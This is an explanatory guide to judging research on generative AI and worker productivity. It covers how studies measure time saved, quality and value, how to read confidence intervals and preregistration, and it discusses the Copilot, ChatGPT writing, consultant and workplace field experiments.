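# How trustworthy is the evidence on AI's effects on worker productivity?

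## What the studies measure and how they are built

Research on AI and worker productivity measures how much more work, or how much better work, people produce when they use AI tools such as chatbots and coding assistants. Most of it dates from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers have since run dozens of experiments and workplace studies on programmers, consultants, call-centre staff and people who write as part of their jobs, and economists use the results in forecasts of economic growth.

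The studies' results differ widely. Programmers with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type, finished a set exercise in 56% less time than programmers without it, according to published results collected in Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026). METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports that experienced developers of open-source software took 19% longer on their own tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Both results can be right because the people, tasks and tools differed. A reader needs to know what the researchers measured and what they compared it with to compare the two results.

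### Speed, quantity, quality and value

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a guide to the methods behind American official figures, defines labour productivity as the quantity of goods and services produced per hour worked. Total factor productivity compares output with all the labour and capital used to produce it. Official statisticians can add up different goods and services, such as cars and haircuts, because they have prices. Researchers studying programmers usually have no price for the work, so they measure a proxy. Of the 14 studies of programmers' productivity pooled in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), nine timed tasks, four counted commits (saved changes to a program) and one counted lines of code. Counts are a weaker measure than time because a developer who saves changes twice as often doubles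 the number of commits without producing anything more.

Time is a better measure, but only alongside quality. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to draft a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, saving 62% of the time. The other accepts the draft as it stands and finishes in six minutes, saving 93%, but passes two errors on to someone else. Lijo therefore pairs time saved with the change in the share of finished pieces that contain a defect, and calculates how long a defect can take to fix before the tool stops saving time overall. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to fix (18 divided by 0.03). Output per hour is a measure of productivity only when quality is equal or measured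 separately.

Value is harder still to measure, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer takes an hour to write a document and an hour to write a pull request (a proposed change to a program), and does four of each in a day. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between these two figures, and is 41% if value is the square root of documents times pull requests, a formula that gives a higher value to a balanced mix. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) derives that the gain in value falls between the other two for people who divide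 their time to get the most value from it, which real workers may not manage.

The gap between time saved on tasks and the true gain in productivity widens as AI makes some tasks very quick. METR (2026) estimated that tasks seven of its technical staff did with the coding tool Claude Code in January 2026 would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without it. The researcher who made the estimate believed the true gain in productivity was substantially lower, because people use AI to do work they would otherwise have skipped.

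### Converting time saved into output per hour

Time saved is the percentage fall in the time a task takes. It is smaller than the corresponding rise in output per hour, and the gap widens as both grow. If a worker saves a fraction *s* of the time, each task takes 1 − *s* times as long as before, so output per hour rises by *s* / (1 − *s*). Conversely, if output per hour rises by a fraction *g*, the time per task falls by *g* / (1 + *g*).

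In Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment, AI cut the time people spent on writing tasks by 40%. A task that took an hour then takes 36 minutes, so output per hour rises by 67%. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) instead reported the change in output per hour. Call-centre agents resolved 14% more customer issues per hour, which equals about 12% less time per issue.

| Change in time per task | An hour's task now takes | Change in output per hour |
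|---|---|---|
| 19% more | 71 minutes | 16% less |
| 12% less | 53 minutes | 14% more |
| 25% less | 45 minutes | 33% more |
| 40% less | 36 minutes | 67% more |
| 56% less | 26 minutes | 127% more |
| 80% less | 12 minutes | 400% more |

Mixing the two scales produces errors that are easy to miss. The plain average of 40% and 14% is 27%, but the average is 26% if both studies are put on the scale of time saved, and 40% if both are put on the scale of output per hour. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, notes that the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 growth forecast uses a 27% saving in labour costs, drawn from these two studies. Merali calls an 81% rise in pay per minute from a new experiment approximately triple that figure. But pay per minute is on the same scale as output per hour. Converted to time saved, 81% becomes about 45%, which is 1.7 times Acemoglu's figure.

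The conversion also assumes that workers fill the freed time with more of the same work, which they may not do. Among the Korean workers surveyed for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), the time people said they saved had almost no correlation (0.008) with the change in output they reported.

### Four ways to build a study

Researchers can't observe the same workers both with and without AI at once, so they use a control group of similar people or similar tasks without the tool. When workers choose whether to use AI, the keen and the skilled may adopt it first, and their existing advantage will look like an effect of the tool, which is called a selection effect. Random assignment avoids this because the groups then differ only by chance. Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026) explain in *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* that this lets researchers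 attribute differences in the results to the tool with high confidence.

In an experiment on set tasks, the researcher writes the tasks and randomly assigns who gets AI. Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, gave each one of 13 AI models or none, and had experienced professionals grade the work. Everyone in a profession faced the same few tasks, so times and grades are easy to compare. The weakness is that set tasks differ from a real job. These took about 26 minutes on average, and nobody had to wait for colleagues or understand an old project.

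A field experiment also assigns AI access at random, but during people's real work. In METR's 2025 study, 16 developers chose 246 tasks from projects they already knew, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Firms can instead randomise by worker, which suits large workforces. Tasks vary a great deal in both designs, which makes the estimates noisy.

When researchers can't randomise who gets AI, they can run a quasi-experiment, which uses an event that gave AI to some people and not to others for reasons unrelated to their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a company that introduced its assistant to call-centre agents in stages, and used the agents still waiting for it as the control group. Others have used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. The method assumes that the two groups' outcomes would have changed in parallel without the event, which no one can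 fully test. The choice of design also seems to affect the results. Coupé and Wu (2025) pooled early studies in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* and found some evidence that experiments give higher estimates than quasi-experiments.

Surveys rely on workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. They are cheap and can reach every kind of job, but respondents have to imagine a month without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Only about 2% of those METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may well be over-represented. The estimates may also be too high, because in METR's 2025 experiment, which collected both developers' own estimates and their recorded times, the developers overrated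 AI's help by about 40 percentage points.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that the studies last from a single session to months and mostly measure output while people have the tool. Most of this work therefore provides little evidence of how people's skills change over years.

### Reading a standard error and a confidence interval

If researchers repeated a study with different workers, the estimate would change somewhat by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated a sound study many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

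METR's estimated 19% slowdown has a wide margin of error. Analysts often measure time on a logarithmic scale, where doubling and halving are steps of equal size. On that scale, the estimate is 0.172 and the standard error, by Lijo's account, is 0.080. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.157, on either side of the estimate, from 0.015 to 0.329. That is equivalent to taking between 2% and 39% more time, so the slowdown could be trivial or severe.

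Researchers call a result statistically significant when the interval excludes zero, as this one barely does. A result that is not significant does not prove there was no effect. In METR's later experiment, the developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, so the data are consistent with either a large speedup or a small slowdown.

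Small studies can reliably detect only large effects. Lijo calculates that METR's first design had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% effect would have required about 1,350 tasks instead of 246. Tasks done by the same person also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks. When Lijo recomputed the confidence interval with a method suited to as few as 16 developers, it ran from 0.2% less time to 42% more, just including zero. A result this close to the threshold should not carry much weight just because it is statistically significant.

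A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation. If the participants don't represent the workers the study is meant to describe, or the records are false, the interval can be narrow and still not include the true effect.

### Working papers and peer review

Before a journal accepts a study, it goes through peer review, in which the editor sends it to a few specialists, called referees, who may demand changes or advise against publication. This process is slow in economics. Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2022), in *Publishing Economics*, found that articles in leading economics journals in 2012 and 2013 had taken more than two years on average from submission to acceptance, compared with six months at two leading natural-science journals. In 2020 the average was still 26 months, and the slowest tenth took 50 months or more, according to Development Impact's *The long slog of publishing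 in economics*.

Economists therefore circulate their studies first as working papers. The best-known series comes from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. Its help page, NBER's *Working Papers*, describes them as preliminary and meant to encourage discussion and revision before publication. AI tools change every few months, so hardly anyone waits for the final version. The call-centre study appeared as a working paper in April 2023, and Acemoglu's forecast drew on it in 2024. The journal version, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), reported a gain of 15%, up from 14% in the working paper. The change was small, but a reader could not have known in 2024 that it would be, and it is worth looking up the latest version of any working paper before relying on its numbers.

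### Why results age

Every estimate describes particular tools at a particular date. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the literature, warns that publication dates may not reflect when researchers ran a study. According to METR's survey report, most of the relevant experimental data come from 2024 or earlier, and the exceptions are METR's own 2025 experiments. Of the 14 programming studies in the meta-analysis, six tested mainly GitHub Copilot. Few of the published estimates concern agents, which are AI systems that carry out a long series of steps on their own. As of March 2026, Imas thought it was too early for the effects of agents such as Claude Code to appear in the data.

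Merali's experiment gives a rough idea of how quickly results become outdated, because its 13 models had different release dates. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people needed by about 8%. At that rate, a tool three years newer would cut the time by a further 22%. But the quality of what people produced with AI did not rise with the computing power used to train the model, even though the models' unaided work improved. The experiment tested chatbots with limited access to other tools, so the 8% figure may not hold for agents.

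Agents also make productivity harder to measure. Some developers in METR's later experiment found it hard to report how long a task took because they worked on something else while the agent ran. When several agents run at once, hours per task is no longer clearly defined, and a study that relies on it may overstate or understate the effect. Older estimates are still evidence about the tools they tested, but applying them to the agents of late 2026 requires a separate argument.

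### The order of checks

The best way to judge a new productivity figure is to start with the study's design: which tool it tested, on which people, with what outcome and what control group. The data come next, since a good design is useless if the records are invented or if nobody else can get the same result from them. If the data are sound, the next step is to check whether other researchers have found the same result with other workers. Even a result that several teams have found may mislead if studies with disappointing results weren't published, so selective reporting comes after that. Only then is it worth checking whether the gain on a single task also shows up in finished products, pay and national statistics. Forecasts come last, because any weakness in the earlier evidence weakens them too.

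## How to read an experiment on set tasks

The experiment on set tasks is the simplest design to check. One of the earliest is Noy and Zhang's ChatGPT experiment, which Acemoglu used in a growth forecast. Two others from the same period tested programmers and management consultants.

### A programming exercise with GitHub Copilot

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, describe an experiment from May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot became generally available. They recruited 95 professional programmers through Upwork, a website where freelancers find work. They randomly assigned 45 to a group with Copilot and 50 to a control group, which could search the web as usual. Everyone had to write a simple web server (a program that answers requests for web pages) in JavaScript. The researchers timed each programmer until the code passed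 twelve automatic tests, which the programmers could read beforehand.

In each group 35 people finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a time saving of 56%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%, which is equivalent to a range from 27% more output per hour to about nine times as much. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Copilot helped with this exercise but poor evidence of how much. The programmers underestimated the gain in productivity, guessing 35% on average, while the measured saving equals 127% more output per hour. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on their productivity.

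Peng and colleagues checked the quality of the code only with the twelve tests, and they note that a standard exercise differs from collaborating on a large project. Two of the four authors worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot, and a third worked for GitHub's owner, Microsoft. These ties don't make the result wrong, but they make results from other organisations more valuable. According to *Dear Diary* (2024), researchers gave set tasks to programmers at ANZ, an Australian bank, and found an average gain of 42% with Copilot.

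### Writing tasks with ChatGPT

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 professionals with university degrees through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. After the first task, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and could use it on the second. The other half signed up for Overleaf, an editor for scientific documents, so both groups had to open an account, but hardly anyone used Overleaf for the second task.

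Noy and Zhang used the first task as a baseline, to compare how much each person changed between the two tasks. ChatGPT cut the time for the second task by 11 minutes, from an average of 27. They report this fall as 0.75 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.95. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's result and the average, and the interval works out at between 30% and 52% less time. Grades for quality rose by 18%.

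Most participants edited ChatGPT's drafts little or not at all. A third reported submitting the first output unedited, and those who reported editing were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text. Graders rated the work of participants who used ChatGPT no higher than ChatGPT's raw output. The experiment therefore compares people's writing with a chatbot's writing more than it tests how well the two work together.

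### Consultants with GPT-4

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, chose some tasks within the model's abilities and some beyond them. They worked with the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, and randomly gave some of its consultants access to GPT-4. They call the boundary of the model's abilities jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

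Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants, some working with GPT-4 and some without. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants who had it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated 40% higher. On a problem outside its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants without it. If half of the participants faced this problem, and a third of that half had no AI, the 95% interval around the 19-point gap extends at most roughly 11 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

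The experiment can't show how much GPT-4 helps consultants overall, because nobody knows what share of their real work the model can do well. AI's abilities also change with every new model, so a task that GPT-4 failed in 2023 may now be easy. The lasting result is that AI can make skilled people worse at a task when they can't tell that the model does it badly.

### Who chose the tasks

The estimated effect depends heavily on which tasks the researchers pick. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, cites an experiment in which Copilot cut the effort of building an app by about 70% for simple tasks and about 20% for more complex ones. With the same tool and equally sound randomisation, a researcher who set only the simple tasks would have reported an effect more than three times as large as one who set only the complex tasks.

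It helps to ask whether a stranger could do the task from the instructions alone. If so, one prompt can give a chatbot all the information it needs, which is rare in an office. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks suited ChatGPT, because the tasks called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing and did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. They chose such tasks partly because their budget for graders would not have covered checking every claim in an open-ended research task.

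The missing fact-checking could make the time saved look much larger than it would be in practice. With ChatGPT, a task took about 16 minutes instead of 27. If fact-checking had added five minutes to the time with ChatGPT, the time saved would have fallen from about 40% to 22%.

### How graders judged the work

Participants always know whether they have AI, but their work can be graded blind, which means the graders don't know which group a piece came from. The graders' hopes or fears about AI then can't affect the marks. Noy and Zhang gave each piece to three experienced professionals from the same occupation, who graded it blind on a scale from 1 to 7 and earned a bonus for agreeing with one another. The correlation between two graders' marks for the same piece was a modest 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averaging makes the marks more reliable. By a standard formula, the average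 of three such marks would have a correlation of about 0.70 with the average from another three graders. Disagreement between blind graders makes an estimate less precise but doesn't favour either group.

Blind grading doesn't stop graders from favoring smooth prose. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines for experiments of this kind, warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or sheer length. A grader who reads a press release for a few minutes may reward its style and miss an invented fact. Automatic tests like those in the Copilot experiment avoid this problem but detect only the faults that someone thought to test for.

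Percentage gains in quality also need care, because the zero point of a grading scale is arbitrary. In Noy and Zhang's experiment the average grade was 3.80 in the control group and 4.53 in the group with ChatGPT, a difference of 19% before statistical adjustment. If the same graders had used a scale from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the averages would have been 2.80 and 3.53, a difference of 26%. Gains measured in standard deviations don't have this problem and are better for comparing experiments.

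### What the pay rewarded

The way an experiment pays participants can push them towards speed or towards care. Peng and colleagues paid $160 to anyone who finished within 30 minutes and progressively less to slower participants, down to $20 for those who took more than 150 minutes. They paid nothing extra for code that a colleague could easily read or maintain, so programmers with Copilot had a strong incentive to accept its suggestions as soon as the tests passed.

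Noy and Zhang paid participants for quality under two schemes. Some earned $1 for each grade point, while others also earned an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7. The time saved was about the same under both schemes, which is reassuring. Noy and Zhang also required a fifth of participants to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, so that time spent could not explain any difference in grades. Grades rose by 0.33 standard deviations in this group, but the group was small and the confidence interval includes zero.

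The payment scheme matters even more when the outcome measured is pay. In 2025, Merali reported that pay per minute rose 81% counting basic pay only, and 146% including bonuses. The bonus doubled a participant's pay for a grade of 5 or more out of 7, so participants earned much more whenever AI raised their grade to that level. A smaller bonus would have produced a smaller percentage for the same work, so the 146% reflects the payment scheme as well as productivity.

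### Who dropped out

Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if people drop out. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, 11% of the group with ChatGPT dropped out, compared with 6% of the control group. If those who struggled with the new tool gave up, the results would overstate its benefit.

Noy and Zhang used a method called Lee bounds to check whether dropout had skewed their results. The control group kept 94% of its members and the treatment group 89%, so the control group has about 5% too many people for a fair comparison. The analyst removes the fastest 5% of the control group and recalculates the effect, then puts them back and removes the slowest 5% instead. Under the method's assumptions, the true effect for people who would have stayed whichever group they were in lies between the two estimates. Noy and Zhang report that their results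 barely depend on dropout.

The Copilot experiment is weaker here because its average times leave out everyone who didn't finish, which was 22% of the programmers with Copilot and 30% of the control group. If the missing programmers were mostly slow, the true time saving may be larger than 56%, since the control group lost more of them. But if Copilot led some people into code they couldn't repair, the saving may be smaller. A more reliable analysis would rank everyone who didn't finish as slower than everyone who did and compare the two groups' medians.

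### Hidden AI use in the control group

A participant working at home can open a chatbot in another window, whatever the instructions. Noy and Zhang checked for this by asking participants and by saving their text every minute, which shows when a large block appears at once. They found that 10% to 20% of the control group had used ChatGPT. In the group with access, 80% used it on the second task.

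Both facts shrink the measured effect. If AI saves everyone who uses it the same amount of time, the difference in average time between the groups equals that amount multiplied by the gap in their rates of use. Here the gap is about 65 percentage points (80% minus 15%), so a measured saving of 11 minutes implies a saving of about 17 minutes for people who used ChatGPT. Noy and Zhang therefore describe their main estimates as lower bounds on the effect of using it.

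The problem has probably grown since then. Only 32% of their participants had ever used ChatGPT before the experiment, whereas a control group in 2026 will include many people who use a chatbot every day. If 90% of the group with access and 50% of the control group used AI, a true saving of 17 minutes would be measured as about 7 minutes, which a reader could easily mistake for the effect of a weaker tool. Merali gave participants their models through a website that recorded use, but it couldn't record use of a different chatbot in another window. An experiment that doesn't report checking whether the control group used AI probably understates AI's effect by an unknown amount.

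### What preregistration adds

Researchers who measure many outcomes can find a significant result by luck. If AI had no effect and a team tested ten unrelated outcomes, there would be a 40% chance that at least one was significant at the usual 5% level. Preregistration guards against this because researchers publish their planned outcomes and analysis before they see the data. A reader can then check whether the paper's main outcome and sample size match the plan, and whether the researchers excluded anyone for reasons that weren't in it.

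Two of the three early experiments, all but the one with Copilot, are described as preregistered, but that label guarantees little on its own, because the date and detail of the plan matter. In *The impact of generative AI on productivity in knowledge work*, Lippens and Van der Linden (2026) commit to one main outcome, an index that combines each person's scores on four tasks, which leaves little room to pick a favourable result afterwards. However, the registry's citation for the entry is dated 22 June 2026, a week after the experiment's listed start on 15 June. The researchers may not have seen any results by then, but a reader should check when they first submitted the plan. Part of the entry is also hidden from the public.

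Noy and Zhang registered their experiment with the American Economic Association. Their paper changed between the March 2023 draft and the version the journal *Science* accepted, and comparing the two shows which findings were stable.

| | Draft of March 2023 | Accepted version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 444 | 453 |
| Measure of productivity | Earnings per minute | Time and grades, separately |
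| Time saved | 37% | 40% |
| Rise in grades, in standard deviations | 0.45 | 0.45 in the text, 0.41 in the chart |
| ChatGPT group who reported submitting its output unedited | 68% | 33% |

Preregistration should expose changes like the new definition of productivity, because the choice of outcome can determine whether a study finds an effect. The change makes little difference here because the p-values for time and grades were both below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero if the tool had no effect. Even if a team tested 20 outcomes that the tool didn't affect and reported only the lowest p-value, that value would be below 0.001 less than 2% of the time.

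The share of people who submitted unedited work is less reliable. Noy and Zhang reported a figure twice as high in their draft as in the accepted version, and it relies on participants' own accounts. The recorded activity is better evidence. In both versions, it shows about three minutes of work after pasting.

### Do short tasks flatter AI?

Set tasks are useful because they isolate the effect of the tool. They also let researchers try things that no employer would allow, such as giving 13 different models to people in the same profession.

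In the blog post *Has anyone actually read the generative AI productivity studies?*, a critic objects that many of the studies rely on "toy simulations of tasks designed by researchers". The description fits the Copilot experiment, whose instructions to participants describe the exercise as a toy server. Noy and Zhang's follow-up surveys also support the objection. Participants who had used ChatGPT in the experiment rated its usefulness at 4.4 out of 5. Two weeks later, those who used it in their jobs rated it at 3.66. About a third of those not using it at work said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it lacked knowledge of their customers or products. Noy and Zhang expected somewhat smaller direct effects in the real economy, and the pooled studies mentioned earlier also suggest this.

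Some features of these experiments, however, can make AI look less useful than it is. Two thirds of the participants who got ChatGPT had never used it before, and the programmers with Copilot had watched a one-minute video. People may gain more with practice. Researchers can also choose tasks that the model fails, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues did.

On balance, the objection casts more doubt on the size of the effects than on their existence. ChatGPT in early 2023 almost certainly made short, generic writing tasks faster. But if such tasks fill a fifth of someone's working week, cutting the time they take by 40% frees only 8% of the week, and the experiment provides no evidence about the other four fifths.

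One remedy is to make the set task more like a job. *CoworkerBench* (2026) puts people and AI agents through the same simulated working day, with an inbox, documents, deadlines and colleagues played by a language model. It compares people with agents, not people with and without AI, so it doesn't measure AI's effect on worker productivity, though the same setting could be used to do so. Realism is also hard to achieve. The clock runs at eight times normal speed, and the researchers dropped seven workdays on two tasks that no one finished because people couldn't make bulk changes to spreadsheets in time.

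### Experiments with newer models

Experiments from 2025 don't clearly show far bigger effects than those from 2023, even though the models had improved. In Merali's 2025 experiment, AI saved about 45% of the time and raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations, averaged over 13 models. Noy and Zhang had found 40% and 0.45 with GPT-3.5 alone. The tasks and people differed, and Merali's average includes older models, so this comparison can't settle whether better models bring much larger gains.

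Merali's comparison between models is more informative, because the participants came from the same pool and did the same tasks. Merali estimated that each year of model progress cut task time by 8%, with a p-value of about 0.04, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 15%. Over three years, that range would mean a further saving of between 1% and 39%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. The main effects in the Copilot and ChatGPT experiments meet that threshold, but the 8% estimate does not.

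Evidence on quality is mixed. In an earlier experiment by Merali, 300 professional translators did 1,800 tasks, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model raised their speed by 12.3% and their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. In the 2025 experiment with consultants, analysts and managers, the same increase cut task time by 6.3% but did not change the quality of assisted work. Merali suggests that people stop improving a piece once it seems good enough. If so, the way people work with AI limits the gains as much as the model does.

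Teaching people a better way to work with AI is also difficult. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), only 34% of pairs who followed a structured procedure for working with AI produced documents that met a set standard of quality, compared with 69% of pairs in the control group, although differences in the time of day may explain part of the gap. Instructions are part of what an experiment tests, so its result may not hold with different instructions.

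Imas's warning about publication dates applies to *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026). In its experiment, staff who run clinical trials corrected information that GPT-4o mini, the model available at the time, had extracted from trial documents. The researchers later built a system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that performed better in their evaluations, but the staff never used it. The staff also timed themselves, which is less reliable than having their times recorded independently.

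The largest gap in this evidence is on work with many steps. Merali separated analysis and writing from tasks that required other tools, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. AI raised basic pay by $0.83 a minute on analysis and writing, but by only $0.18 a minute on tasks that required other tools, and the smaller figure was not statistically significant. Participants had only a chatbot, so they had to carry out most of the steps in those tasks by hand. AI agents can now do many of these steps, so the $0.18 estimate is the most likely to be out of date.

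## How to read a study inside a workplace

Experiments on set tasks don't show whether the gains carry over to a real job. Studies inside companies can help answer that, but researchers have less control there. Employees may ignore the tool, managers often decide who gets it first, and the only measure of output may be what the company's software records.

### Programmers at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three field experiments in which companies randomized their programmers' access to GitHub Copilot. Microsoft began in September 2022 with 1,746 developers, and the consultancy Accenture in July 2023 with 320. Both kept a control group without Copilot for several months. An unnamed electronics manufacturer gave it to all 3,054 of its developers in the autumn of 2023, but in a random order. At the time, Copilot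 could not carry out a whole task on its own.

The main outcome, the number of pull requests each developer completed per week, rose by 26% among developers who used Copilot. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. That range is wide for a study of almost 5,000 people because programmers' recorded output is very uneven. Before the experiment, Microsoft's developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, and individual developers completed none in well over half of their weeks. The records also include a week with 892, although Cui and colleagues capped such values.

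The three companies' results were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, with standard errors of 13, 19 and 43 points. Cui and colleagues averaged them, weighting each result by one divided by the square of its standard error. This gives Microsoft 64% of the weight, Accenture 30% and the manufacturer 6%. The 26% average is therefore mainly evidence about programmers at Microsoft, which owns Copilot.

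Accenture ran another experiment, which it abandoned after layoffs that affected 42% of the participants. The records of who used Copilot are missing, but under cautious assumptions pull requests fell by 39%, with a standard error of 37 points. Including this experiment lowers the combined estimate from 26% to 21%. Cui and colleagues report this openly, but they published no earlier plan showing which experiments and outcomes they meant to put first. The study's entry in a public registry, *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (2024), dates from October 2024, after all the experiments had ended.

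The estimated effect in this study depends on the outcome measured. Commits rose by 14%, with an interval that includes zero, while builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) rose by 38%. More builds could mean more work, or more trial and error with suggestions that fail. At Accenture the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%, which fits the trial-and-error explanation. At Microsoft that share hardly changed, and colleagues reviewing the code approved it about 10% more often. Cui and colleagues have since published the study in the journal *Management Science*.

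### Offering a tool and using it

The 26% applies only to developers who used Copilot, and many of those offered it did not. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised that share to 42.5%, but Microsoft gave the control group access in April, so the two groups' use of Copilot differed greatly for only a short time.

Researchers compare everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who was not, whether or not they used it. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the selection effect, because the keenest developers sign up first. Comparing by offer measures the effect of offering the tool, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. To estimate the effect of using the tool, researchers divide that result by the difference between the groups in the share of people who used it. In the ChatGPT writing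 tasks, an average saving of 11 minutes implied a saving of about 17 minutes for people who used it.

Suppose a company offers an AI tool to 100 employees and 40 of them use it. The 100 produce 10% more on average than a control group without the tool. If the offer changed nothing for the 60 who didn't use it, the whole gain came from the 40 users, who must have produced 25% more on average (10 divided by 0.4).

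The calculation is valid only if the offer has no effect except through use of the tool. At Accenture, the developers with access to Copilot also got a training session, and the company asked their managers to encourage them to use it. If a manager also pushed for more output in general, the estimate of Copilot's effect would include the result. Dividing also enlarges the standard error. If the 10% in the example has a standard error of 4 points, the 25% has one of 10, so the larger figure is no more certain than the smaller one.

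Before the control groups got access, developers at Microsoft and Accenture who were offered Copilot completed 4.7% more pull requests than those who weren't. The confidence interval runs from 2% fewer to 12% more, so the effect of offering access was not statistically significant. The 26% estimate uses more data, including the manufacturer's, and gives more weight to the weeks when the groups' use of Copilot differed most.

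A company that plans to buy licences and let staff decide whether to use them should start from the effect of offering the tool. The effect of using it is more relevant to forecasting what happens when everyone uses such tools, but only if reluctant workers would gain as much as willing ones, which an experiment with voluntary use can't establish.

### Email and meetings at 66 firms

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of jobs. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave a random half of 7,137 workers six months of access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent in each program, but the researchers could not see the content of anyone's work.

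The workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email before the experiment. Being offered Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours (standard error 0.19). For regular users, who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated fall was 3.6 hours, or 31%. People replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they seem to have done a similar amount of email in less time.

The figure for regular users is probably too high. The calculation attributes the whole effect of the offer to them and none to anyone else, including someone who used Copilot in 40% of the weeks. Workers offered Copilot used it in 41% of the weeks on average, so there were many such people, and some of them presumably saved time too. The 1.3-hour figure, about 3% of a 40-hour week, doesn't have this problem.

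Part of the fall in email time may also come from how the software measures it. The software counts a session as continuing until 15 minutes pass without the worker opening another message, so a session can include idle time. Workers with Copilot did their email in fewer sessions, and the software may therefore have counted less idle time between messages.

Workers used Copilot most in meetings, but their time in meetings didn't fall. It rose by an estimated five minutes a week, with an interval from roughly zero to ten minutes. For the time taken to complete a document, the interval runs from a 10% decrease to a 5% increase. Neither result is statistically significant, but the meeting estimate is precise enough to rule out a worthwhile average saving, while the document data are too noisy to rule out much.

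An average near zero can include real changes in opposite directions. The companion report *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) found as many firms with significant falls in meeting time as with significant increases. Dillon and colleagues think people can change their email habits on their own but need coworkers' agreement to change meetings. The median worker in the study had just one close colleague with Copilot, so the experiment provides little evidence of what happens when a whole team has it.

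Firms also differed in how often their workers used the tool, from 6% of weeks at the lowest to 75% at the highest. A worker's firm predicted their use better than how they had worked before. This is a reason not to apply one company's result to another, even when the jobs look alike.

### Comparing changes over time

Most companies don't randomise who gets a new tool, so researchers turn to quasi-experiments. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had records for 5,172 call-centre agents who answered technical questions by chat for a software company. In late 2020 and early 2021 the company introduced an assistant, built on an early GPT model, that suggested replies. The company gave 1,636 of the agents access to it.

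Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. This gap of almost 50% exaggerates the assistant's effect, because the agents who got it were already resolving 2.0 an hour beforehand. They also gained experience over the period, which makes agents faster with or without AI.

A method called difference-in-differences deals with both problems by comparing changes instead of levels. In an invented example, agents who get AI go from 2.0 to 2.6 issues an hour over three months, an improvement of 0.6, while agents still waiting for it go from 1.7 to 2.0, an improvement of 0.3. If the first group would also have improved by 0.3 without AI, the effect of AI is the remaining 0.3. The waiting group's lower starting point doesn't matter, because the calculation uses only the changes.

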